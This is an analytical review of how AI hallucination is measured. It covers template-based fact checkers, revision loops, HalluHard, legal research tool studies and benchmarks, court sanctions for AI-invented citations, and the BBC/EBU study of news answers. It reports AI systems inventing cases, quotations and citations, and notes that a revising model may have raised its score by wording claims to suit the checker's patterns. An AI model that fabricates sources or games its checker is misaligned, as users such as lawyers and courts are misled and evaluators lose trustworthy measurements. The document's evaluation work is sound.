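Santillana also trained small open models on explanations generated by a template from the listed facts. In English, Qwen2.5-3B's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.982, and a model with only 1 billion parameters reached 0.981. Both beat every large model in the comparison. The training texts and the facts used for scoring came from the same rules, so the models could score this high by learning to fill in the template. Santillana acknowledges this and calls for tests on other kinds of text.

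The trained models made 5.6 claims per answer and covered 97% of the listed facts, which suggests that the lists are short, averaging about six facts per case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than seven supported claims per English answer but covered only 73% of the list, or roughly four facts. About three of its supported claims must have repeated a fact or stated something that wasn't on the list. Coverage is therefore exact only relative to Santillana's rules, and a useful explanation of why a move worked might not count towards it.

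The checker can also miss invented details. In one case, the data named two drivers and included a note that one had protected a teammate. A model wrote that the teammate was Verstappen and described a swing in the title fight, neither of which was in the data. Its text still scored perfect precision because the checker had no claim types for these statements.

*Pitwall* (Santillana, 2026) describes a system that writes live race commentary. A model trained on template text was accurate but terse. Santillana then trained four models on livelier text that had passed a fact check. When the input contained little more than the leader's name and tyre age, three of them invented rivals or gaps between cars. The fourth, Phi-4-mini, used vague phrases instead. This was a small, informal test, but it suggests that a model can learn a detailed style from accurate examples and then invent details when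 the input has too few to support that style.

Santillana decided that an omission does little harm in live commentary, while a false statement about a named driver could damage the service's reputation. The F1 score gives coverage too much weight for that use.

### Sending errors and omissions back to the model

A list of facts can also guide revisions. In Santillana's method, a model writes an answer, and the checker returns the claims that the data contradicts and the facts that the answer omits. The model corrects those claims, adds the missing facts and submits the new version for another check. After a few rounds, gpt-5.4-mini's precision rose from 0.640 to 0.881.

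The checker that guided the revisions also produced both scores. It found claims by matching fixed text patterns. Santillana reports in *Pitwall* that a pattern-based extractor found at most 2 claims in free-form texts that contained between 4 and 15. The model could therefore have raised its score partly by wording its claims in ways the patterns recognised.

Returning the missing facts should make the model less likely to raise its precision by deleting difficult claims. However, Santillana gives no coverage figure for the revised answers, despite saying the method improves both precision and coverage.

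In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) tested a similar loop and graded the results with separate measures. Their checker lists facts that a text omits, adds or gets wrong, and another model revises the output up to three times. When the task was to extract structured data from text, the loop raised scores by up to 9.9 points out of 100 on one collection and 6.6 on another. When the task was to write text from data, as in the racing study, the gains in the main results were under half a point because the original texts were already good and left little to correct.

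The source of the feedback made a large difference. In one of the extraction tests, the score fell from 67.5 to below 59 when models revised using only their own criticism. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also warn that a checker's mistakes can cause needless edits.

Even a successful correction can damage the rest of an answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) compares two editing methods given the same evidence. One raised the support score by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intended meaning in only 16% of cases. The other raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90%.

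*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested revisions of open-ended writing with a critic model that had not guided them. The critic preferred accepted revisions to the original drafts about 70% of the time, and rejected revisions about 52% of the time. A similar test of the racing answers would show whether they had improved by a standard other than the checker's own.

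### Tasks without a complete list

Few tasks come with data that a program can use to list every relevant fact. People can instead verify a checklist for each question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* does this for 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, with an average of 15 items each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of 14 models, but its answers missed 29.2% of the items and contradicted 4.1%. Some omissions occurred because the model failed to recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, its score rose from 58.7 to 73.7.

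Unlike the F1 score, this test penalises contradictions more heavily than omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 38.6% of items and contradicted 2.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 30.5% and contradicted 5.9%. Claude finished slightly ahead.

Another option is to build the list from a source document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical notes that AI tools draft from recorded consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors. The researchers used language models to extract facts from transcripts and check the resulting lists. On consultations written for the test, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had listed.

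Fox and colleagues then removed single facts from accurate notes and asked judge models to score the complete and altered versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the versions apart when a fact had been added or changed, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the question did not solve the problem.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Some omissions were especially hard to catch because another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact.

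## Conversations with citations: the HalluHard test

A checker with timing data and transcripts can list the facts an answer should contain. Someone who asks a chatbot about case law or medical research has no such list, but can ask for sources and read them. HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, automates asking for the sources and reading them. Each conversation has three questions, and the model must cite a source for its factual claims.

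### The conversations

The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. One is whether a court would admit testimony that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the medical questions from guidelines such as those of NICE, a British health body. The papers and guidelines are old enough that the models had probably seen them in training. Half of the papers have over 1,000 citations and the other half have between 5 and 30, so the test covers both famous and obscure work.

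After each answer, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources. For legal questions, the instruction requires a citation at the end of each sentence that relies on an outside source.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions from each of three fields (law, research and medicine) and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer. With three answers per conversation, that makes up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. For coding, they used all 200 questions.

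### One claim, two verdicts

In an example from HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the test's website, a user asks a model to recommend a simple hallucination test. The model suggests SimpleQA, cites the 2024 paper that introduced it, and writes that its questions "cover diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The checker handles such a claim in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A model picks out the claim and its citation. It skips sources that the answer lists without using, and expressions of uncertainty.
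2. **Search.** Another model writes a search query, receives five results and decides whether it needs more. It can search up to five times.
3. **Reading.** After each search, the software typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It keeps the passages closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. **Verdicts.** GPT-5-mini decides whether the cited work exists as described, and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

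The SimpleQA paper exists and the citation is correct, so the reference passes. But the paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim about "time-sensitive knowledge" is wrong and the content fails. Either failure makes a claim a hallucination, so this one counts even though its reference is correct.

A reference fails if any detail in it is wrong, and the content fails if the source supports only part of the claim. The checker rejected one reference to a physics article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. But a claim does not count as a hallucination if the checker cannot open the pages it needs, or if the model says it would have to look something up.

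### Checking code

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the checker instead flags commands that install a non-existent package, lines that import one, and uses of functions or options that the real package lacks. For example, a program might call `pandas.read_jsonl`, but the data library pandas has no such function.

For coding questions, GPT-5-mini with web search reads the whole answer, because the answer itself may define a function that looks invented. One error fails the answer, so the coding rate is a percentage of answers, while the rates for the other three fields are percentages of claims.

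### How reliable the checker is

On about 120 claims, the checker agreed with the joint verdict of two postgraduates for 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. An OpenAI model with web search did about as well, at 98.0% and 84.9%, but cost roughly three times as much. The extraction step found all 120 claims that both people had listed and eight more, only one of which was a mistake.

With a sample of 120, the 87.9% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the claims came from only ten answers, all to research questions, and claims in the same answer tend to share a topic and sources. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. People may agree with the checker more often when they review its verdicts than when they label the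 claims from scratch. Fan and colleagues report no similar checks for medicine or code.

Many of the disagreements about content were over how strictly to judge a claim. One answer cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to guide struggling students with questions, and added a few sample questions for a physics class. The checker rejected the claim because the samples were not in the book, while the human annotators accepted it. The checker was too lenient on a claim about a legal case over the product name "Fish-Fri". It accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that, according to the human reviewer, went beyond what the court had said.

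If the checker misjudged 12% of claims and every mistake went the same way, the true rate behind a published 30% could be 18% or 42%. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the error in the published rate is probably smaller. The validation is good enough to support a gap of 30 points between two systems, but not a ranking based on gaps of two or three points.

### Results with and without search

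The table shows the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
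| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where both models did very badly without it. It didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus in coding. Many of the legal questions are like those in bar exams and rest on established rules and leading cases, which probably appear many times in the models' training data. That may be why the models could cite legal sources from memory much better than scientific papers.

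More capable models generally had lower hallucination rates. Without search or extended reasoning, the average fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Some small models beat larger ones on Vectara's summary tests, which supply the source text, but in HalluHard a model without search has to remember its sources. Rates were also higher on less common subjects. In coding, GPT-5 without reasoning failed on 29% of answers in Python, a very widely used language, and on over 60% in Elixir and Scala, which are less common.

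The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus with search hallucinated "in about 30 percent of cases", wording close to the paper's. In three of the four fields, a "case" is one claim, so the share of answers with an error is far higher. If 30% of claims failed independently, 83% of the five-claim samples would contain at least one failure, though the figure would be lower if failures were concentrated in the same samples.

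Sampling the same number of claims from every answer stops long answers from counting more than short ones. Fan and colleagues argue that it also reduces the need to measure coverage, since a model can't improve its score just by writing less. But a model that makes only safe, general statements will still get a lower hallucination rate than one that gives details.

In May 2026 the HalluHard website still described the same 950 questions and listed Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search as the strongest systems. It gave about 30% for both, although the paper's figure for GPT-5.2 is 38.2%. Both developers have since released much stronger models, so the results are now more useful for showing how search affects different kinds of error than for choosing a model.

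### Invented sources and misreported ones

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also give separate failure rates for references and content. GPT-5.2 Thinking without search failed on 28.1% of references and 73.8% of content. They conclude that misreporting a source is far more common than citing a bad one. But under their published instructions, the checker automatically fails the content of any claim whose reference has failed, so the content figure seems to include the reference failures.

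Subtracting reference failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source which does not support them.

| Research questions | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

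Misreporting is still the more common failure, but without search the gap is modest for Opus. (Not every bad reference is an invention, as the physics article's page number shows.)

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. Among claims with a good reference, the share that the source did not support also fell, from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus. For GPT-5.2, the share of all claims that misreported a real source hardly changed, because many more claims now cited a real source.

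Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not directly open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model citing such a paper may have read only the abstract, and it has to supply the details from memory or leave them out. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopaedic pages. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two models. If so, part of Opus's lead comes from choosing sources it could read. Those sources suit someone who wants a method explained, but not someone who needs to know exactly what the original paper reported.

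### Why later answers are worse

In law, research and medicine, error rates tended to rise from one answer to the next. Each time a model answers, it receives the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, and may treat those mistakes as fact. Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from the first answer reappeared later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

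Five of the seven models they examined repeated fewer than one in ten of their wrong references, so direct repetition may not be the main cause. A model can build on an earlier error without citing the same source again. The follow-up questions may also be harder. For law, the second model is instructed to ask for something specific about precedents, cases or principles, and a narrower question often needs a more obscure source. A tester could separate the two explanations by correcting the mistakes in the earlier answers and then asking the same follow-up questions.

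In coding, the error rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations often began with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent packages. This makes it more likely that changes in the questions also explain some of the rise in errors in the other fields.

### What extra reasoning did

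For legal questions, Fan and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned before answering.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

A little reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but more had no consistent effect. The rise at medium effort could be due to chance. When Fan and colleagues ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three levels of randomness in word choice, its rate on legal questions varied between 64.6% and 69.4% with no clear pattern.

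HalluHard suggests that reasoning also leads to longer answers, which have more chances to go wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at high effort. More claims would raise the number of errors, but they would raise the percentage of claims that are wrong only if the extra claims were harder to get right. Length could matter more in coding, where a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's coding error rate in three languages but raised it in Python, from 28.7% to 34.7%.

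GPT-5.2's rate for medical questions was 72.7% without reasoning and 74.0% with it. Reasoning can't supply the text of a guideline that the model hasn't memorized, though it can help the model apply a rule it has learned. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models also had nearly equal average rates, 76.8% and 75.8%.

Reasoning might instead help a model to recognise what it doesn't know. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented works and to answer wrongly about the obscure ones. They suspect that a model has usually seen a little about an obscure work, enough to prompt a guess. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 declined more often, especially on obscure works, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

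### What a failed claim means

Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output that has no support in the model's training or in the documents in the conversation. Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so the test uses citations as a substitute. If a cited source exists and contains the claim, the researchers take this as evidence that the model drew on it, although the model may have added the citation afterwards. The paper describes a requirement for word-for-word quotations, which would be stronger evidence, but the published prompt asks only for citations.

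A failed claim isn't necessarily false either. Suppose a model correctly writes that the Calder Street pool reopened in May 2025, but cites the council's minutes of 12 June when they are dated 13 June. A reader would probably find the right minutes and confirm the claim, but HalluHard would count it as a hallucination. The test therefore measures faithfulness to the cited source rather than factuality, and its rule is stricter than most readers would apply.

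Requiring citations creates some of the errors. Models answering without search gave bad references for 28% to 39% of research claims, and most of these would disappear if the models didn't have to cite papers, because they would have no titles or page numbers to get wrong. Some of the claims attached to those references would still be false, but other claims, including some that misreport a real source, may be true and cite the wrong paper. To find out how many, Fan and colleagues would have had to ask the same questions without requiring citations and check whether the claims were true.

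### Do the results without search matter?

One could argue that only the results with search matter, because ChatGPT searches the web by default and few people would ask a model to give exact page references from memory. On that view, the 60% for Opus mostly reflects an unrealistic task, and 30% is the relevant figure.

But software companies often use models without search, and their customers may still ask for sources. The test also doesn't penalize a model for saying that it can't verify a source, so a model without search can avoid errors. The high error rates show that models usually produced a citation anyway. However, the prompt told them to cite sources and didn't mention that they could decline, so the rates are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem.

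Relying only on the scores with search is also difficult because they cover just two developers' models. The checker couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned for Gemini, and the open models had no built-in search. A score with search depends on the search tool as well as the model, so it may not apply when a company connects the same model to its own documents. Those scores are still the better guide for someone using a chatbot that searches. The scores without search are a good reason to look up every reference that a model gives from memory.

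## Legal research tools and court filings

The models in HalluHard had to cite cases from memory when they had no search. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, sell tools that search the companies' own databases of cases and statutes, then write an answer with linked citations. In principle, these tools should never cite an invented case. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study based mainly at Stanford, tested how reliable their answers were.

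### What the vendors claimed

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content, and one of its executives said retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero". Neither company had published test results to support these claims.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis used the word "hallucination" differently. A Thomson Reuters executive used it for made-up cases and statutes, while a company press release defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are completely false. The LexisNexis promise covered only whether a link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in every answer.

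### The questions and the labels

The researchers put together 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the evaluation, so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

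The researchers graded every answer by hand. The table adapts their example question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Constitution protects that right under *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | incomplete |
| The tool declines to answer | incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | hallucinated |
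| No | hallucinated |

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement. An accurate answer counted as correct even if it covered only part of the question, so the labels are a poor measure of coverage. Another grader relabelled 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with the original label for 85% of them.

### The rates

The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

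| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did worse than all three legal tools, with a hallucination rate a little over 40%. The researchers had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages declining to answer, so the comparison probably makes the legal tools look somewhat better than they were.

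Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions without a full answer. When they did answer fully, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool were wrong about as often as GPT-4, and only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were equally likely per word, Lexis+ AI answers of Westlaw's length would have had a hallucination rate of about 26%. On that rough estimate, length accounts for around half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

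### Real cases that hold something else

One answer from Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender's taking back the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as returning part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite. Another answer credited a court with recognising players' intellectual property in the game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

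Lexis+ AI made similar mistakes. It described a California rule allowing police to search a car when the driver cannot produce documents, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

HalluHard would class most of these as content errors, because the references are genuine. A lawyer who only checks that the link works will miss them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that whether a case supports a claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings.

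The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could look for the likely causes of each error. Many errors had more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Westlaw's main problem was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. The search had often found useful documents that the model then misread, so a better search engine alone would not have fixed most of Westlaw's errors.

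Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the flags, which are meant to protect lawyers from outdated cases, made claims based on those cases harder to check.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not test Westlaw's tool. The only Thomson Reuters product it covered was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of guides and checklists instead of case law. Thomson Reuters replied that the study had not used the product as intended. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the executive's "nearly zero" remark had been about the Westlaw tool.

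The objection that the study had tested the wrong product was fair, but Thomson Reuters was largely responsible for the problem. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the study came out, and the researchers ran the same questions again. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw tool had nearly twice the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI.

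Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, then objected that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never asked. In the company's own tests, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements, the tool was about 90% accurate.

Each figure could be right for the questions it was based on. Magesh and colleagues say their rate is not an estimate for everyday use, and that they chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled or changing. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed, and even 90% accuracy would mean it hadn't. Unusual questions also can't explain all the errors, because hallucination rates were still high for general research questions, such as those from bar exams. But only the vendors know what their customers ask, and Dahn's post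 did not include the questions or answers behind the 90%.

LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate and that the researchers had used a broad definition of hallucination. It also pointed out that it had released a new version in late April 2024, just after the researchers tested its tool. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not cover that version.

### Later tests

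The 2024 rates are out of date. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4 at the time, and models are much better now. People still quote the rates as current. In 2026, for example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* stated in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%.

In October 2025, *VLAIR*, a study by the evaluation company Vals AI, tested three newer legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. Vals AI also gave the questions to lawyers, a comparison missing from the Stanford study. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained nothing incorrect. According to Alexi's press release on Business Wire, its tool scored 80% and the lawyers 71%.

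LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the overall scores of all four products were within four points of each other, so the specialised tools had little advantage over ChatGPT on that measure. The lawyers' result shows that using a lawyer instead of an AI tool doesn't eliminate mistakes.

However, the test does not measure the products in the Stanford study. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all missing. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withhold their scores after taking part, the published scores will tend to be the better ones.

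The review *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that researchers are slow to produce evaluations of legal research tools, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on a different task. Meanwhile, the products keep changing. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes newer features that compare the laws of all 50 states. Westlaw promises "current and thorough findings" from these comparisons, but neither vendor gives much technical detail.

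Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### A benchmark that gives no credit for a material hallucination

Legal work also involves reading a client's documents. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, built a benchmark for this kind of work, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. It has 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. In a public example, the model reads the contracts of a company for sale and reports which restrict a change of ownership.

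Three judge models check each piece of work against a list of criteria. The score for a task is the share of judges that rate the work as meeting every criterion. Version 1.1 also checks the work against the task's documents. Any "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero, but minor errors do not.

Suppose a report makes 50 claims, and the only error is a claim that the company's largest customer cannot cancel its contract after a sale. Averaging over claims would give the report a score of 98%. Harvey's benchmark would give it zero, which is closer to how a buyer who relied on the report would see it. The Stanford study also failed a whole answer for one error, but it did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones.

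The results below are from 3 December 2026.

| Model (highest setting) | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark met a higher average share of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but came tenth. It produced about 200 material hallucinations over the 120 tasks, compared with about four for Astra for Law.

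Astra for Law scored 20.8%, and nearly all of the credit it lost came from unmet criteria rather than from hallucinations, since four hallucinations could have caused it to fail at most four tasks. Missing even one criterion is enough to lose credit for a task. If a task had 40 criteria (an invented number) and a model met each with a probability of 94.4%, it would meet all of them only about 10% of the time. This strictness prevents a model from doing well with short, safe answers, but it makes the headline score a poor measure of hallucination, and the last column is a better one.

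The rule also makes the judges' mistakes more serious, since one false alarm can cancel an otherwise perfect report. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers and found little sign that the judges favoured their own developers' models, but that doesn't show how often they are wrong.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have also filed documents that cite invented cases, often after using an ordinary chatbot. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings, describes it in detail.

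The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to find cases to oppose the airline's request to dismiss the claim. They said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

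In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them both for failing to check the fake opinions and for defending them after the court had raised the problem.

Later penalties have been larger. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that another New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

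Courts also deal with subtler errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking statements from an AI tool in Westlaw, a paid legal research service, without confirming them.

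### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes a decision in his database if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The material is usually a fake citation, but it can also be a false quotation or a misrepresented case. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He makes some exceptions for decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

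The list grew from 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) to 206 that July (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 on 17 May 2026, according to Charlotin's own page. By 10 October it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. *Commit or Abstain?* gives a slightly later count of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

Most of the people involved are not lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), in a passage updated in April 2026, reports 1,345 incidents, of which 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 involved lawyers and 16 involved judges.

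### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI, so we can't calculate how often such filings contain errors. The number of them has certainly risen. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* describes a study that ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. If use grew that much and the share of AI-assisted filings that cite a fake case fell by half, the number of such filings would still be nine times as high.

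Even that estimate of use is uncertain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises research that relies on the same detector, because the benchmark cited for the detector's accuracy did not include legal text. Such detectors also tend to wrongly flag writing by people using a second language.

The database's count of fake cases is also incomplete, because a case enters only if someone notices it, a court addresses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision. He told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were many more. Detection has probably improved since then, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and software, including a tool Charlotin built, can check references automatically. Better detection raises the count even if people make no more mistakes than before.

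We can infer little about the error rate from the total number of cases alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose the database has 2,000 cases. If courts catch one in ten filings with hallucinated material and there have been 1 million AI-assisted filings, the error rate is 2%. If they catch half and there have been 10 million AI-assisted filings, the rate is 0.04%.

The database also can't show which kinds of error are most common. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations are the largest category, but they are also the easiest to prove, since a search for the case finds nothing. When the case is real, someone has to read it to discover that it holds the opposite of what a filing claims. The Stanford study suggests that such errors are common in tools that search before answering, so courts may be missing many of them.

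Similar failures occur outside the courts. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the welfare system. The report had cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model.

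## News answers from AI assistants

Few people will check what a chatbot writes about the news, whereas courts and opposing lawyers have a reason to look up a cited case. About 7% of people used an AI assistant for news each week in 2025, according to a Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries. That October, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists rated assistants' answers to news questions by hand.

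### How the journalists rated the answers

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part in the study, working in 14 languages. They used 30 core questions taken from their audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, on default settings.

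Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies' software from their websites, and they lifted the blocks for the test. The organisers removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts and any direct quotations are right.
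- **Sourcing:** whether the sources given support the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the reader can tell one from the other.
- **Editorialisation:** whether the answer adds a value judgement that is missing from the broadcaster's report it relies on.
- **Context:** whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

For each criterion, the journalist chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer that didn't link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true.

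### Results by assistant

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some kind of issue in 81%. The first two rows below are the published rates, and the others come from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
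| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
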